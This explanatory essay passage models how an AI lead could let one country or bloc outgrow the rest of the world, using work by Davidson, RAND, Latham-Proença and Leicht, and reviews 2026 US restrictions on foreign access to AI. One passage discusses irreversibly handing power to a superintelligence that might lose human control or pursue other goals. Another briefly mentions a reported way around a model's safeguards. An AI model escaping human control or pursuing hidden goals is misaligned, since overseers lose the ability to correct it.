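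The leader's recovery time would depend on when the cut-off came. Under Davidson's equation, an economy that loses two-thirds of its output needs 2/g years to regain it, where g is its growth rate just before the loss. For the larger bloc in the table, that is 33 years at the start, 13 years in year 10, a little over 3 years in year 15 and 16 months in year 16. If the smaller bloc could somehow avoid any loss of its own, a cut-off in the first twelve and a half years would leave it larger than the leader, and therefore on course to win. After that, the leader would stay ahead despite the loss. The leader's share at that point is only 75 percent, so most of the outsiders' leverage would be gone well before the leader produced nearly everything.

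In practice, a cut-off would hurt the outsiders too, since they would lose the leader's AI. But a supplier who meant to use one would have reason to do so early, when the leader's growth still looked fairly ordinary and it was hardest to persuade voters that such a drastic step was justified.

One commenter on Davidson's essay thought that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or refused to trade with it. The commenter added that refusing to trade might not stop the country, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material it takes to start a robot economy.

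In the essay, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, whose machines, buildings and other physical capital are worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of machines able to build more machines would need about nine doublings to overtake everyone else. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, or nine years at one doubling a year. Davidson originally thought the slower rate likelier soon after AI could do all work, though he has since become more open to faster growth. An embargo that deprived the company of half its starting machines would delay it by only one doubling, but an embargo on a part that every new machine needed would stop its growth until it learned to make the part.

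The best example of such a part is a chip made with ASML's machines. Davidson suggested in the discussion that ASML could refuse a leading AI company's terms, wait about six months and deal with the next company to catch up. Much of what ASML knows is on offline computers or in its employees' heads, so hacking would not be enough to copy it. The commenter thought a company with vastly superhuman AI would get around a refusal, perhaps by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or outbidding it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson still expected a delay of many months. Neither could point to evidence, but they agreed that ASML was about the hardest case for the AI company.

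### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Followers can copy the discoveries a leader has to make, which is part of how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. DeepSeek's R1 model built on training methods from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and Davidson thinks that chart alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train a new model on the answers of one they rent, and a competitor can buy a robot and take it apart to copy it.

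To protect its country's AI lead, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable foreign sales. An American AI company that sells to a German manufacturer gets all the revenue, but the whole country bears the resulting loss of its lead, so the company has little reason to hold back. A ban would make the United States poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese companies.

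Davidson also expects most new machines to be built abroad, because AI is most valuable alongside factories, skilled workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. For example, American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners could keep much of the gain, but a single AI company could charge enough to take most of it. Outside leverage during cognitive automation would therefore depend partly on how many companies sold frontier AI, the most capable models.

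In the discussion of the essay, the same commenter objected that people would copy at human speed. If AI had made research a hundred times faster, a German engineer who took a year to understand a new American robot would be studying something long obsolete. Davidson answered that German engineers would have capable AI as well. Both agreed that copying would be too slow if only one country had such AI, so they disagreed largely about whether other countries would have access to it.

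Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only by making a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He can imagine an American-led bloc doing this to leave authoritarian countries behind, or a small group doing it after seizing power in Washington. He thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies, and he is unsure whether other countries would copy the technology fast enough to keep the American share below 90 percent.

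A leader might also claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to capture most of the rest. Foreign land and fuel would then matter very little to that country.

### RAND's simulations

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses a more detailed model to examine when a lead in AI fades and when it reinforces itself. Sytsma calls an advantage decisive when the gap keeps widening and the follower can do nothing to close it in time. The term describes an economic position, which a country might or might not use to dominate others.

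The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it and in their AI hardware. Some versions add a gap in ordinary capital. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying works in the other direction, as do saturated markets and shortages of hardware. In the simplest version, with plenty of hardware, two equations describe the race:

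change in the quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × usage gap

change in the usage gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × usage gap

If λx and λz are negative, both leads would fade by themselves, but the gap still grows if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. β measures how much the AI improves with wider use, and ρ measures how much its use widens as it improves. In one of Sytsma's examples, leads fade at 20 percent a year but β and ρ are both 0.9. The gap widens because β × ρ is 0.81 and λx × λz is only 0.04. In another, leads fade at 25 percent a year and the two feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1. The follower catches up because β × ρ is 0.005, less than the 0.0625 for λx × λz.

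The real values of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 races. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3 to 24 months. After 20 years, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower in about half of the races. At that ratio, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten. In about a fifth of the races, the gap tended to close. In the remaining races it was widening slowly, and the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

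These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. λx ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, so a lead in AI quality reinforced itself in roughly 62 percent of the races, as it might if AI did the research to improve AI. About 78 percent of those races ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others, and they produced 96 percent of all such gaps. Extreme gaps are therefore rare in this model unless AI progress is self-reinforcing.

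Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In the more effective policy, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of new hardware.

| Strength of denial | Hundredfold gap avoided if AI progress feeds on itself | Hundredfold gap avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
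| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

The last column rests on only about 80 races. A milder policy, aimed at keeping the leader's products out of other countries' markets, avoided the hundredfold gap less than 1 percent of the time when AI progress fed on itself and at most 19 percent of the time otherwise. Acting earlier helped a good deal. When AI progress fed on itself, strong denial worked in about a quarter of the races if it began early, but its success rate fell quickly as the leader pulled away.

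Sytsma does not model trade in goods between the blocs, which limits what the results imply about leverage. In the model, the follower loses nothing by adopting a denial policy, and how it could impose one is left out. A country can deny a leader chips or machines only if it makes something the leader can't buy elsewhere. Sytsma points out that trade might also narrow the gap between the blocs, or widen it if, for example, a follower that could import cheap AI-made goods put less effort into its own industry. The model also has only one kind of good, so a shortage of copper can't slow either bloc down. The results support acting early, but they can't show whether a follower would have enough leverage to act at all.

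### What a fixed delay would do

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gets a much smaller gap by assuming that poorer countries receive the same boost to growth as the richest ones, only later. In this model, machines take over a task when they become cheaper than people. That happens later in a poor country, where wages are low and machines are expensive to import, power and repair. In the main scenario, growth in the richest economies rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and poorer countries follow ten years later.

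If B is the full boost to annual growth and D is the delay in years, a poor country's income would eventually be e^(B × D) times as high without the delay. With a boost of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years, that is e^1.6, or about five times. The factor is 2.2 for a five-year delay and about 25 for a 20-year delay. In the main scenario, the gap stops widening after 25 years, but nothing in the model closes it.

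The follower stays a fixed number of years behind the leader in both Davidson's equation and Latham-Proença's model. In Davidson's equation the leader keeps accelerating, so the same delay produces a larger gap every year. Growth in Latham-Proença's model levels off at 18 percent, an unmeasured figure from an earlier simulation. The size of the gap therefore depends mainly on how fast growth eventually becomes and how long copying takes.

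Models like these can show which quantities matter most and how they combine, but they can't predict the year outside leverage would end, because their main inputs are guesses and they leave out most of what governments do. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop a leader from pulling ahead. None of the models includes seizing a mine, breaking a treaty or giving a poorer country free access to AI.

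### Chokepoints and computing in return for access

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht considers what countries without frontier AI should do if the more dramatic forecasts are right. He thinks they might still get richer in absolute terms, as they would have without AI, but lose any ability to resist what the leading AI countries wanted from them.

Leicht warns middle powers against trying to become self-sufficient. A government that makes its firms use weaker domestic AI raises their costs, so it soon has to protect those firms as well, and then their customers. South Korea and Taiwan protected industries for a time and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Most middle powers today have aging populations and would fall further behind while they protected their industries. Washington would also have no interest in bargaining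 for a copy of the American AI industry that was a few years out of date.

Leicht instead recommends that countries offer electricity and sites for computing to American AI companies, which are short of both at home, in return for full access to their models. He argues that the United States would find it hard to go back on such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. That holds only while computing is scarce, because a company with spare capacity can move its work to another host.

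Leicht also wants middle powers to hold on to whatever will stay scarce as AI becomes abundant. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have their places in the chip supply chain. Germany, Italy and Japan have manufacturing skills, and India makes medicines on a large scale. AI might design a cancer drug, but somebody still has to test and manufacture it. Leicht doesn't expect any of these positions to last, but he thinks they would give countries money and time to find the next one. That seems reasonable during cognitive automation, though under full automation there might not be a next one.

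In a June 2026 interview, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. The group could afford this, but he doubted that it would happen. The project would need around 3 million advanced American chips, and Washington would have little reason to sell them. To get them, the allies could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory. They would then be using leverage that may be temporary to gain independence from the United States, an unusually lasting benefit.

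### Using the rivalry with China

Davidson's plan for middle powers, which Forethought published in 2026, relies on competition between the United States and China. He thinks it is unclear which of the two would develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, or which would then build robots and factories faster. While this remains unclear, the United States needs its allies' chips, factories and diplomatic support. The plan is for these allies to ask for frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and for comparable access for their armed forces.

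Davidson hopes that access might be enough to keep these countries economically important. For that to happen, AI companies would have to capture only a small part of the value their models create, as inventors of widely useful technologies often have. Most of that value would also have to come from combining AI with factories, workers and expertise outside the United States. Levy Yeyati's estimates for Brazil suggest that keeping the AI companies' share small matters most in local services.

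Middle powers need an alternative to make their demands credible, and Davidson thinks the only one is China. They would have to be willing to send chips and chipmaking equipment there if Washington refused them access. The Great Lakes nations played France and Britain against each other in the same way, and the strategy would fail for the same reason if one side won. The threat is hard to believe at present, because Washington can block sales of ASML's machines, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection. Davidson accepts that politicians are far from discussing the idea now. He also suggests less drastic steps, such as using so much American AI that its makers would lose a lot of money by cutting a country off, or investing in the companies in exchange for guarantees.

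In case the United States pulls ahead anyway, Davidson wants middle powers to secure a promise that will outlast their leverage, namely that superintelligence will refuse to help anyone crush them. The United States could still become as rich as it liked and defend itself. It would give up only the option of conquest, which Davidson thinks it doesn't much want, and in return other countries would cooperate and not attack its data centers. The middle powers' citizens might be poor compared with Americans but very well off by today's standards.

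Davidson himself doubts that this would work, because the promise would bind only if no later American government could undo it. He calls this "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". Other countries could not confirm it just by checking how the developers trained the model. He expects any such transfer to happen gradually, with no clear moment when people lost the ability to take back control, so middle powers would not know when they had become safe. They might also hand power to a machine that turned out to pursue other goals.

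Countries also have to make the demand early, because they lose bargaining power as the United States pulls ahead. Davidson suggests starting with smaller requests, such as asking the United States to publish the rules that govern AI in its government and to require that military AI obey international law. Those rules would be easier to change later, but a foreign government could at least notice the change.

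### How the scenarios compare with late 2026

American policy toward foreign users of AI changed several times in 2026. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January, asked whether AI might separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution had. It described the administration as seeking global dominance through technology exports. Davidson expects something close to this from a country whose companies want foreign customers, and such exports would tend to spread the technology.

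In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Leicht notes that the first list included no company or government outside the United States, and that the US government intervened when Anthropic proposed to expand the list. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It disagreed about the danger but had to switch both models off for every customer, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's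 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The suspension lasted 18 days and was not aimed at winning concessions. But it showed that a contract with an AI company does not guarantee access, which weakens Leicht's proposal that countries deal with companies because Washington is unreliable. It also showed that cutting off foreigners can do harm at home when a company can't quickly separate them from its other customers. That harm would shrink once companies had built systems to check nationality.

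In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organizations could use the newest AI models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

Countries that lose access to American models can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far these trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, vary with the method. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using a different index, shows the gap shrinking from almost 10 months in late 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap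 of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers may tune models to do well on public ones. All these figures compare released models, and AI companies keep some stronger models to themselves.

A three-month delay would cause only a small loss in Latham-Proença's model. With a growth boost of 16 percentage points, the formula gives e^0.04, or a loss of about 4 percent. The model's ten-year delay comes from the time it takes to install machines and reorganize work, which downloading an AI model would not shorten. Short delays matter more in direct contests such as hacking, where, as Leicht points out, no level of ability is good enough if the attacker's AI is better.

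Leicht doubts that open-weight models will keep up. Chinese companies seem to be moving away from releasing them freely, and training costs are rising faster than the companies can raise money. American policy adds to the pressure. On November 15 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule meant to stop companies in restricted countries from using advanced American chips remotely in third-country data centers. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule covers sales to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and adds license requirements for five more countries.

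Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make many of the strongest open-weight models. To the extent that these companies train their models on American chips abroad, countries that lose American AI would fall back on a supply that Washington can also restrict.
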